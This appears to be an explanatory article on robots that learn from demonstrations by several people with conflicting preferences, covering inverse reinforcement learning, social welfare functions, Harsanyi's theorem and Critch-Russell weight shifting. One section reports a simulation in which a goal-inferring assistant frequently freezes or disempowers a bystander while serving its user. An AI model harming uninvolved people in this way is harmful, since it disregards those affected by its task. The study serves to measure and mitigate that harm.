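# Apprenticeship learning from several human principals with conflicting preferences

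## Learning a task from one person, and from several

Apprenticeship learning methods let a robot learn a task by watching a person do it. The demonstration shows the goal, so nobody has to write it down. Most of the theory assumes a single teacher, but two people may take turns driving the same robot, for instance by remote control, and want different things from it. After observing each of them, the robot has to act by itself on behalf of both.

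*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) states this problem formally. A footnote in a follow-up with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that shows most of the difficulty. In it, two people control a robot that acts on their behalf. The papers call them operators or principals. The robot can take three actions, and nothing anyone does changes the situation. Researchers call actions in such a setting "arms", after the levers on slot machines. Each operator assigns each arm a number, called a reward or utility, that measures how good the arm is for them. The robot never sees these numbers.

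| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Operator 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

One can picture three rooms that the robot might clean: operator 1's study, a shared kitchen and operator 2's study. Both people care most about their own study, somewhat less about the kitchen, and not at all about the other person's study. The kitchen is the best choice for the pair and nobody's favourite. If both operators simply drive the robot to the room they like best, the robot sees arm 1 and arm 3 and never sees arm 2. (Each person's numbers add up to 1, a convention that gives the two of them equal weight.)

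### States, actions and rewards

In most real tasks, the situation changes as the robot acts. The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines by its parts. It has a set of states, which are the situations the robot can be in, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. The definition also specifies how the process starts, how long it runs, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

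A policy is a rule for behaving. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, describe it as a mapping from states to actions, which may be random. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect:

value of π = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a driving simulator in its experiments. A car travels along a highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The state records which lane the car is in and where the other cars are. Three of the five actions steer the car into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or the right. A policy specifies what the car does in every state. The three-arm example has only one state,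 so a policy there is just a choice of arm.

The reward function is the hard part to specify. For driving, someone has to decide how bad a collision is compared with driving onto the verge, and how much a preference for the right-hand lane should count against either. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for "driving well". In their experience, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

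### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward and the computer looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In apprenticeship learning, in the sense used here, the robot then acts on the reward function it has inferred.

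Copying the person's actions directly, a method known as behaviour cloning, is simpler and works for many tasks, but it can fail when the robot ends up somewhere the person never went. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing some expert routes. A cloned policy has learned to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no basis for choosing a turn at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere on the map.

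This inference has a basic flaw, however, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Less trivial rewards can also share an optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer separate the harmless differences between rewards from the harmful ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best, so one can ignore the reward's scale when there is a single demonstrator. Other differences do change the best policy, but perhaps only in states the demonstrator never entered, where the data provide no evidence about which reward is correct.

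Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). In the driving task φ(s) is a list of numbers recording such things as whether the car is in the right lane and whether it has just hit something. The weights w, which say how much the driver cares about each feature, are unknown. But they are the same at every step, so they can come outside the expectation:

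value of π = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are discounted counts of how often each feature turns up when the robot follows π. If the robot's counts equal the demonstrator's, the two collect the same reward whatever the weights are. If the two count vectors lie within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the rewards differ by at most ε.

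Their algorithm works towards such a match in rounds, starting from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the largest margin falls below ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then matches the demonstrator's counts to within ε, but the weights from the last round may still be quite wrong.

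To test this, one author drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, and the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced each style. Under the nice style, the demonstration had a count of 0.598 for the right lane and none for collisions, and the learned policy had 0.604 and 0.0001. Under the nasty style, the collision count was 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. The weights were also sensible, negative on collisions for the nice style and positive for the nasty one. Nobody had specified a true reward for any style, so Abbeel and Ng could compare only the counts and how the driving looked, and they picked each final policy by inspection.

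The algorithm was run separately for each driving style. The method does not address what a car should do when a nice driver and a nasty driver share it.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

People do not drive optimally, and then matching counts leaves another gap. Many different mixtures of policies can produce the same feature counts, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the earlier method gives no reason to prefer one to another. Their answer is to choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the counts and is otherwise as spread out as possible, meaning that it has maximum entropy. In a world where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form. The probability of a path ζ with feature counts f(ζ) is

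P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely than worse ones. The robot fits θ by making the observed paths as probable as it can. At the best fit the expected counts match the observed ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over.

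The simple formula can give wrong predictions when outcomes are uncertain. Gleave and Toyer describe a choice between a safe route and a shortcut that ends badly half the time. The formula in effect treats the demonstrator as having some power to choose the lucky outcome, so it can predict that a sensible person would take the shortcut. A later version, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the person's choices, not the randomness of the world.

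For a single choice among arms, the same idea gives the noisy-choice model that Fickinger and colleagues use for their operators:

P(operator pulls arm a) ∝ exp(β × reward of a)

The parameter β, the operator's rationality, measures how reliably the person picks better arms. At β = 0 they pull at random, and as β approaches infinity they pull only their favourite. Operator 1 in the example has utilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. At β = 10 the three exponentials are e⁶ ≈ 403, e⁴ ≈ 55 and e⁰ = 1, so they pull arm 1 about 88 per cent of the time, arm 2 about 12 per cent, and arm 3 about once in 460 pulls. The mistakes are informative here because an operator who makes one tends to pull their second-favourite arm.

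In a one-step task the path is the action, so the two formulas coincide. In longer tasks, applying the noise to whole paths can give different results from applying it to each step. Ziebart and colleagues draw three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first turn. Noise over whole paths gives each route a probability of one third, but noise at each turn gives the third route one half and the two that share a turn one quarter each, although the traveller has no reason to prefer the third.

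The researchers tested the path version on data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over twelve weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles, using a road map with over 300,000 segments. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79 per cent of the distance, against 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The researchers pooled all the trips and described the result as the drivers' "collective utility function". That seems reasonable for professionals doing the same job, who probably weigh time and turns in much the same way. But the method would also return a single set of weights for drivers who disagreed.

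### One human and one robot with the same goal

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator does the task, well or badly, as if the robot were not there. But a person who knows that a robot is learning from them may do better to behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players are rewarded according to it. The robot therefore benefits from helping the human get what they want. If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, without wanting any itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither has to be added as a separate goal.

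Apprenticeship learning becomes a special case with a learning phase, in which the human demonstrates, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expert demonstration, one that earns the most immediate reward, is sometimes not the human's best move. In their example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot at first considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

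Suppose θ = 0.49, so that the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. From this the robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the immediate reward drops by 0.02 to 1.00, but the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to the human, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

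Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The second option is better than staples alone once θ exceeds 41/92, about 0.45, and by symmetry it is better than paperclips alone until θ reaches 51/92, about 0.55. An expert would make one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5, but in the best joint strategy the human does so throughout this range, and the robot infers from the action that θ lies within it.

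The researchers also ran a grid simulation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, in which a demonstrator steered a robot and the robot then used maximum-entropy inference to work out which places were valuable. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. A computer-generated instructive demonstrator took the robot's learning method into account. It accepted less reward so that the features of its path would more closely match those the robot would expect under the true reward. In the pictured example, it visited both areas of high reward. Robots that learned from instructive demonstrations did better on all the measures used. They did best when they assumed a moderately noisy human, because a robot learns nothing if it assumes the human acts purely at random, and if it assumes the human is perfect, it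 cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that teaching helps but not how well people teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still warn designers to expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour, because doing so benefits those users. When the robot shares the user's goal, it benefits too. They briefly mention a version in which the robot serves a group of people whose objectives may compete, but leave it for others to study.

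### Several people with different goals

Fickinger and colleagues studied that version under the name multi-principal apprenticeship learning. N humans and one robot share a Markov decision process that has no reward function. Each human h has a private reward function R_h, which the robot does not know, and provides one or more demonstrations. A social welfare function W combines the N private rewards into one objective, for example by adding them. A mechanism is a rule that maps everyone's demonstrations to a policy for the robot. The measure of success is the policy's welfare under the true rewards, W(R₁, …, R_N).

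In the most obvious mechanism, the robot runs inverse reinforcement learning on each person's demonstrations separately, uses W to combine the inferred rewards, and computes the best policy for the result. If the inference yields a range of possible rewards, the robot can maximise expected welfare over that range.

Earlier work learned from several demonstrators who shared an underlying aim. The follow-up paper cites one method for experts of differing and known skill, and another for teachers whose rewards are random variations on a shared one. In such cases, extra teachers provide more data about the same underlying aim. When the rewards really differ, there are three problems that are easy to confuse: what the joint goal should be, what each person's reward is, and what the operators have reason to demonstrate.

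With several principals, unlike with one, someone would still have to choose the robot's goal even if the robot knew every utility in the table. Adding the rewards selects arm 2, while always deferring to operator 1 selects arm 1, and the utilities don't determine which rule is right.

Inference also gets harder with more than one person. With one person, the robot can do well without learning the reward, because it only has to match the features of that person's demonstrations. The running example shows how feature matching fails with two. Suppose the features record which arm the robot pulls, and the two operators give equal numbers of demonstrations, each always pulling their favourite arm. The pooled demonstrations are then half arm 1 and half arm 3. A robot that matches them gives each operator an average of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, or 0.6 between them, when arm 2 would have given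 0.8. The robot has done as well as its teachers did on average, but this falls short because neither of them was trying to serve both. To find arm 2, the robot has to know how much each person values an arm they did not choose.

Ambiguity about the scale of utilities is harmless with one person, but it matters when several people's utilities are added together. Multiplying operator 1's utilities by ten doesn't change the behaviour of an operator who always pulls the favourite arm, but it changes the sums to 6, 4.4 and 0.6, which makes arm 1 the best instead. The convention that each person's utilities add up to 1 removes this problem by assumption, since the demonstrations can't determine the scale.

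The robot aims at the welfare of the group, while each operator aims at their own reward. Operator 1 gets 0.4 if the robot settles on arm 2 and 0.6 if it settles on arm 1, so they may have reason to demonstrate whatever makes the robot more likely to choose arm 1. Operator 2 has the same reason to steer it towards arm 3. Even if the two never control the robot at the same time, its later behaviour depends on both of them, so they are in a game with each other as well as with the robot. Fickinger and colleagues write that the multi-principal game is "no longer fully cooperative".

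This changes how the robot should interpret an operator who passes over their favourite arm. Under the noisy-choice model, the operator has made a mistake. In the assistance game with one human, the operator may instead be giving up a little reward to teach the robot their preferences more accurately. With several principals, the operator may also be giving up a little reward to mislead the robot about those preferences. The robot cannot distinguish these cases from a single pull of the arm.

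## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

Sensible social welfare functions can lead a robot to different actions. Fickinger and colleagues give two examples, the utilitarian sum and the egalitarian minimum, and use the sum for their results. A third, the Nash product, comes from John Nash's work on bargaining. If u₁, …, u_N are the utilities that the N principals get from a policy, the three functions are:

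- utilitarian sum: u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N
- egalitarian minimum: the smallest of u₁, …, u_N
- Nash product: u₁ × u₂ × … × u_N

In the example with two studies and a kitchen, all three favour the kitchen. It has the largest sum (0.8), the largest minimum (0.4) and the largest product (0.16). But they disagree about a group of three in which two people want the same thing:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
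| Operator 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Operator 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Operator 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |

Arm 1 maximizes the sum but gives operator 3 nothing. Arm 2 maximizes both the minimum and the product, but it gives operators 1 and 2 a quarter of what they could have had, and operator 3 little.

A robot that can choose at random has better options. If it pulls arm 1 with probability p and arm 3 otherwise, operators 1 and 2 expect 0.8p each and operator 3 expects 0.7(1 − p). The product is 0.448 × p²(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3, where the three expect about 0.53, 0.53 and 0.23. The minimum is largest when everyone expects the same amount, so 0.8p = 0.7(1 − p). The robot then pulls arm 1 about 47 per cent of the time and arm 3 about 53 per cent, and everyone expects about 0.37. Shifting any probability to arm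 2 makes both results worse. Maximizing the sum still means pulling arm 1 every time.

Only the product lottery depends on how many operators share each set of tastes. If 99 operators shared operator 1's tastes and one had operator 3's, the product lottery would give arm 1 a probability of 99 per cent, in proportion to its supporters, while the minimum lottery would keep it at 47 per cent.

### A family of welfare functions

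Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, treat all three functions as members of one family, the generalised p-means:

M_p = ( (u₁ᵖ + … + u_Nᵖ) / N )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the N-th root of the product, which ranks them the same way as the product. As p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lower values of p put more emphasis on whoever is worst off. According to Kim and colleagues, this is the only class of functions that meets several standard conditions. For example, raising someone's utility must never lower welfare, swapping people's names must change nothing, and multiplying everyone's utilities by the same factor must leave the ranking unchanged.

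In the three-operator example, a robot that must choose one arm switches from arm 2 to arm 1 when p rises past about 0.33. Few people have a view on whether p should be 0.3 or 0.4. Kim and colleagues therefore compute a small portfolio of policies, chosen so that for every p up to 1, at least one policy achieves a set fraction of the best possible welfare. In one test case, staff at a health programme must decide which participants to contact on a limited budget. Three policies were enough to guarantee 60 per cent of the best welfare at every p, and they treated age and education groups quite differently. Someone still has to choose a policy, but the staff can compare what happens to each group, which is easier to debate than the value of an exponent.

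The welfare function can be applied to a lottery in two ways. The calculation above applied it to each person's expected reward, a method called scalarised expected returns. The other method, expected scalarised returns, applies it to the outcome of each run and then takes the average. The two methods give the same result for the sum but very different results for the minimum and the product. Any single run of the lottery ends in arm 1 or arm 3, so somebody gets nothing and both the minimum and the product are zero. A robot using expected scalarised returns with either function therefore picks arm 2, even when it is free to randomise. Kim and colleagues suggest using expected scalarised returns when the outcome of one execution matters, and scalarised expected returns when the policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate. A robot that cleans every day fits the latter case, since operator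 3 gets their turn within the week.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The sum may look like the crudest of these functions, given what it did to operator 3. But in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes the alternatives look worse than they first appear. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with very little mathematics. It has three premises:

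1. Each person ranks lotteries in line with expected utility theory. Their ranking is complete and consistent, and adding the same chance of some third prospect to two options never reverses their order. No outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities cannot offset it. It follows that one can give outcomes numbers such that the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability.
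2. The overall ranking, which for present purposes is the robot's, also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds it better, it is better overall. The name for this is ex ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

The conclusion is that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

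Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The overall scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The problem is to find x, the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

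Consider two coin tosses. In one, either both get their fruit or both get coconuts. In the other, the coin decides which of the two gets their fruit, and the other person gets a coconut. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry either way, so neither minds which coin toss takes place. By premise 3, they are equally good overall. By premise 2, the value of each is the average of its outcomes:

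½x + ½ × 0 = ½ × value(apple, coconut) + ½ × value(coconut, strawberry)

So x is the sum of a part that depends on Ann's fruit and a part that depends on Bob's. If Bob always gets a coconut, only Ann's ranking matters, so the first part is a times a constant w, the value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. The second part is s times a similar constant v, so x = wa + vs.

The minimum therefore has to violate one of the premises, depending on how the robot applies it. Applying it to expectations violates premise 2, because arm 1 and arm 3 each score 0 but the lottery between them scores 0.37. Under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either. If the robot instead applies the minimum to single runs, it violates premise 3 by picking arm 2, which gives the operators 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, when all three would prefer the lottery and its 0.37. The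 product violates the same premises in the same two cases. A weighted sum with positive weights never ranks arm 2 best.

The strength of Harsanyi's argument depends on its premises, and critics have attacked each of the contentious ones. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sorts the replies into technical worries about the theorems, doubts about the premises, and doubts about what the utility numbers mean.

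Peter Diamond raised the best-known doubt about premise 2 in 1967. Suppose the kitchen is locked and the robot can clean only one of the two studies. Summing the operators' utilities gives 0.6 for cleaning either study and 0.6 for tossing a coin between them. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, because it gives both operators a chance. A defender can answer that if people care about having had a fair chance, their utilities ought to include it. That saves the premise, but then a reward that depends only on which arm is chosen no longer captures what people want.

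Someone who thinks equality matters in itself may object to Premise 3. They may prefer the coin toss in which Ann and Bob both get their fruit or both get coconuts to the one that always leaves exactly one of them with a coconut. Premise 3 rules this preference out because Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two tosses. Greaves also cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people deserve the final word on their tastes but not on matters of fact. A unanimous preference between lotteries may rest on conflicting factual beliefs, and then it is less clear that anyone should defer to it.

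Amartya Sen and John Weymark question what the numbers measure. Harsanyi's utilities summarise how someone ranks lotteries, but nothing in the theorem shows that they also measure how well off the person is. The square roots of the same numbers would rank sure outcomes identically. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" probably had no precise scale before decision theory, so he gave a vague word a definite meaning and did not confuse two quantities. This dispute seems less pressing for a robot, because its designers can promise to serve people's preferences without any claim about well-being. But they can't avoid a related criticism, which Greaves accepts, that the theorem leads only to a weighted sum and does not determine the weights.

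### Putting different people on one scale

The weights can determine which policy is chosen. In the three-operator example, arm 1 beats arm 3 by 1.6 to 0.7 when everyone counts equally, but arm 3 wins once operator 3's weight is more than 16/7 (about 2.3) times each of the others'. Anyone defending one set of weights over another has to say how large a gain for one person matches a given gain for someone else.

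People make such judgements all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Many economists, including the influential early example of Lionel Robbins, have held that these comparisons are meaningless because nobody has direct access to another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that a person's utility depends on their situation and psychological traits, through laws that are the same for everyone. An observer who estimates those laws will often be wrong, especially about people from a very different culture, but there is still a fact to estimate. He concedes that outsiders may be unable to check some claims, such as a group's claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art in which the outsiders see nothing.

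Different welfare functions need different comparisons between people. Harsanyi points out that the sum requires comparable differences, so a gain of 0.1 must be worth the same for each person, but each person's zero doesn't matter. The minimum requires comparable levels, to identify who is worst off. The product is unusual because changing one person's units doesn't change its ranking. For example, multiplying operator 3's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. But moving a person's zero can change the ranking. If operator 3 got an extra 0.5 from every arm, the product for arm 1 would rise from 0 to 0.32, against 0.032 for arm 2, and the choice of arm would flip. This may be acceptable where there is a natural zero, such as what each person would have without the robot. Some bandit algorithms, which learn which arm to pull, use the Nash product as their objective.

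A robot watching people drive knows much less about them than a friend with a spare ticket does, so it needs a convention for comparing their utilities. Fickinger and colleagues use the "unit-sum" convention, in which each person's utilities add up to 1. They also rely on it when they bound distortion, the worst-case loss of welfare when a robot learns only people's rankings. The convention is attractive because nobody gains by claiming to feel everything more strongly than other people.

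This convention favours people with narrow tastes, though. Someone who cares about a single arm gives it a value of 1, while someone who likes two arms equally can give each only 0.5. If the robot serves one person of each kind and their tastes don't overlap, it always chooses the arm that the person with narrow tastes wants. If everyone's best arm were instead worth 1 and their worst 0, the two people's favourites would tie.

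The unit-sum convention also favours people with little at stake. An operator who needs a clean study because of severe asthma gets the same total as one who would find it pleasant. A person who would be fairly happy with any arm also loses influence. In the kitchen example, adding one third to each of operator 1's utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would give 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17 after rescaling, which halves the differences between arms.

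The list of arms also affects the weights, even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a designer replaces "clean operator 1's study" with three arms that clean it in different orders, and operator 1 likes all three equally. Operator 1's unscaled utilities now total 2.2, so after rescaling the kitchen is worth only 0.18 to them. The kitchen's summed utility falls from 0.8 to 0.58, and operator 2's study, at 0.6, becomes the best choice for the group.

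Another convention counts the smallest improvement a person can notice as one unit for everybody, so people with more at stake can have more units. Ng defends comparing people's utilities in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and draws on this idea, which the economist Francis Edgeworth called the just perceivable increment of happiness. It deals with the asthma case, but a robot can't infer these increments from which arm someone pulls. For apprenticeship learning, unit-sum seems defensible mainly because the demonstrations contain no better basis for comparison, and designers should probably check whether their results hold under a different convention.

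### When principals disagree about the facts

So far the principals have wanted different things but agreed about how the world works. Harsanyi's fixed weights depend on that agreement. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) find that when a machine's principals have different beliefs, the weights have to change over time.

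Their standard is Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one principal more without giving another less, where each principal judges the policies by their own beliefs. When the machine may randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy for two principals maximises

w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ is an expectation under principal 1's beliefs and U₁ is their utility. Now split each expectation according to what the robot might observe. An observation o contributes

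w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ given o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ given o]

and the robot should choose the best action for each o separately. So once it has seen o, it acts as if the weights were w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). Whoever gave the observation a higher probability now counts for more. If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and drop out, which gives back Harsanyi's fixed weights. This is the situation in Fickinger and colleagues' model, where everyone faces the same decision process and knows how it works.

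Both papers illustrate the result with a cake. A robot will give the whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, which is effectively a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both an expected value of 27. With roughly equal weights it always splits the cake, and with very unequal weights it favours the same person whatever the colour.

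A smaller disagreement isn't enough to justify a bet on a single cake. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure, betting would be worth 18 to each of them, less than the 20 they would get from splitting. But small disagreements add up over many cakes. Suppose that a cake arrives every day, that Alice thinks each one has a 60 per cent chance of being red, that Bob thinks the chance is 40 per cent, and that they start with equal weights. Every red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every green one divides it by 1.5. Giving one person the whole cake beats splitting it when that person's weight, w, is more than twice the other's, w′, because 30w then exceeds 20w + 20w′. Once there have been two more red cakes than green, the ratio is 2.25, and Alice gets every cake whole until the ratio falls below 2. If Alice is right about the odds, the ratio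 keeps drifting upwards, and eventually Bob stops getting cake permanently.

This seems harsh on Bob, who made a modest error about colours and still likes cake as much as he ever did. Critch grants that the pattern is a little counterintuitive, but argues that the players must accept it or pass up a deal they both prefer.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because both principals expect to gain only because their beliefs conflict. In the single-cake example, the bet produces a total utility of 30 whether the cake is red or green, and splitting produces 40, so the bet makes the pair worse off on average under any single view of the odds. Mongin and d'Aspremont had this situation in mind when they objected to deferring to unanimous preferences. Someone may also predict badly because they had less schooling or less information, and the robot would then give less weight to the interests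 of people who already know less.

Critch and Russell soften this by assuming that the principals know each other's beliefs, have had the chance to learn from one another, and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for his information. The unsolved problems he lists include principals misreporting their beliefs and the choice of starting weights. Pareto optimality does not determine those weights, so a machine that ignores player 2 altogether can still be Pareto optimal. Critch and Russell add that the contract only works if the loser still honours it after the bet is settled. The theorem seems a good guide to what two well-informed parties might sign, but members of a household have usually not agreed to such a bet, and it seems a poor guide to how a robot should treat them.

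### People who are not principals

All of these rules give zero weight to anyone who is not on the list of principals, even if the robot works in their house. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens to such a person. A user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, which reappears elsewhere when they reach it. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user.

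They measured the bystander's empowerment, which is how much the bystander's own actions affected where it ended up three steps later. The bystander counted as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The figures are the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

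| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Moves around the grid and pushes boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Moves around the grid, pushes and pulls boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27 to 96 per cent needs some care because the study counts any loss, however small. A figure of 43 per cent means that in most layouts the bystander was no worse off than with a random assistant. The layouts also weren't a neutral sample of shared spaces, because the program that made them started the user in a spot where boxes could trap them. The differences between the columns are more informative. The objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants, but it did for the two stronger ones. With the power to freeze the bystander, the gap was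 69 percentage points on the same layouts.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way. They think the other assistant has less reason to do this because it already assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment. In some other layouts, the assistant did harm without interfering. The bystander started boxed into a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant never learned to move the box.

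The researchers also tried to remedy this by adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. They used 110 layouts of a slightly different task, and in 106 of them an assistant working for the user alone disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander collected more reward and the user collected less. Yang and colleagues write that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, so including the bystander still requires a choice of weights. In apprenticeship learning, a bystander who never drives the robot also provides no demonstrations from which to infer a reward. Empowerment can serve as a substitute because the assistant doesn't need to know what the bystander wants, although it does need to know what the bystander can do.

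## What demonstrations reveal, with few of them and with many

A principal who operates the robot gives it some evidence about what they want, but often much less than it needs. For example, a principal who never makes mistakes pulls their favourite arm every time, so the robot learns which arm that is from the first pull and nothing more from later pulls.

### A compromise that nobody demonstrates

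In the example with two studies and a kitchen, the operators' utilities are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). If they never make mistakes, neither pulls arm 2, the kitchen. But two people with utilities (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), who don't care about the kitchen, would behave exactly the same way.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed utility if both value the kitchen | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
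| Summed utility if neither does | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of pulls in either case | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The right choice is arm 2 in one case and anything but arm 2 in the other. Since the demonstrations are the same in both cases, no method of interpreting them can be right both times, however many demonstrations it has.

The robot could use assumptions about people's typical utilities. For example, it could start by treating all unit-sum utilities as equally likely. Once it knows an operator's favourite arm, that operator's expected utility is 11/18 (about 0.61) for that arm and 7/36 (about 0.19) for each of the others. The expected sums across operators are then 0.81 for arm 1, 0.39 for arm 2 and 0.81 for arm 3, so the robot cleans a study. This choice is reasonable given what the robot knows, but it is wrong in the running example, and further demonstrations will never correct it.

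Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast between one principal and several. If a single human is perfectly reliable, a robot that watches and then repeats what it saw settles on the best arm. With several humans, for some utilities the robot falls short in every round it acts.

### Learning from an operator's mistakes

Operators who sometimes pull the wrong arm reveal more. Dividing the noisy-choice formula for one arm by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

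log( P(arm a) / P(arm b) ) = β × (reward of a − reward of b)

At β = 2, operator 1's three exponentials are about 3.32, 2.23 and 1, so the operator pulls arm 1 about 51 per cent of the time, arm 2 about 34 per cent and arm 3 about 15 per cent. The logarithm of 51/34 is about 0.4, and dividing by β gives 0.2, the true gap between the operator's utilities for arms 1 and 2. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.6 between arms 1 and 3.

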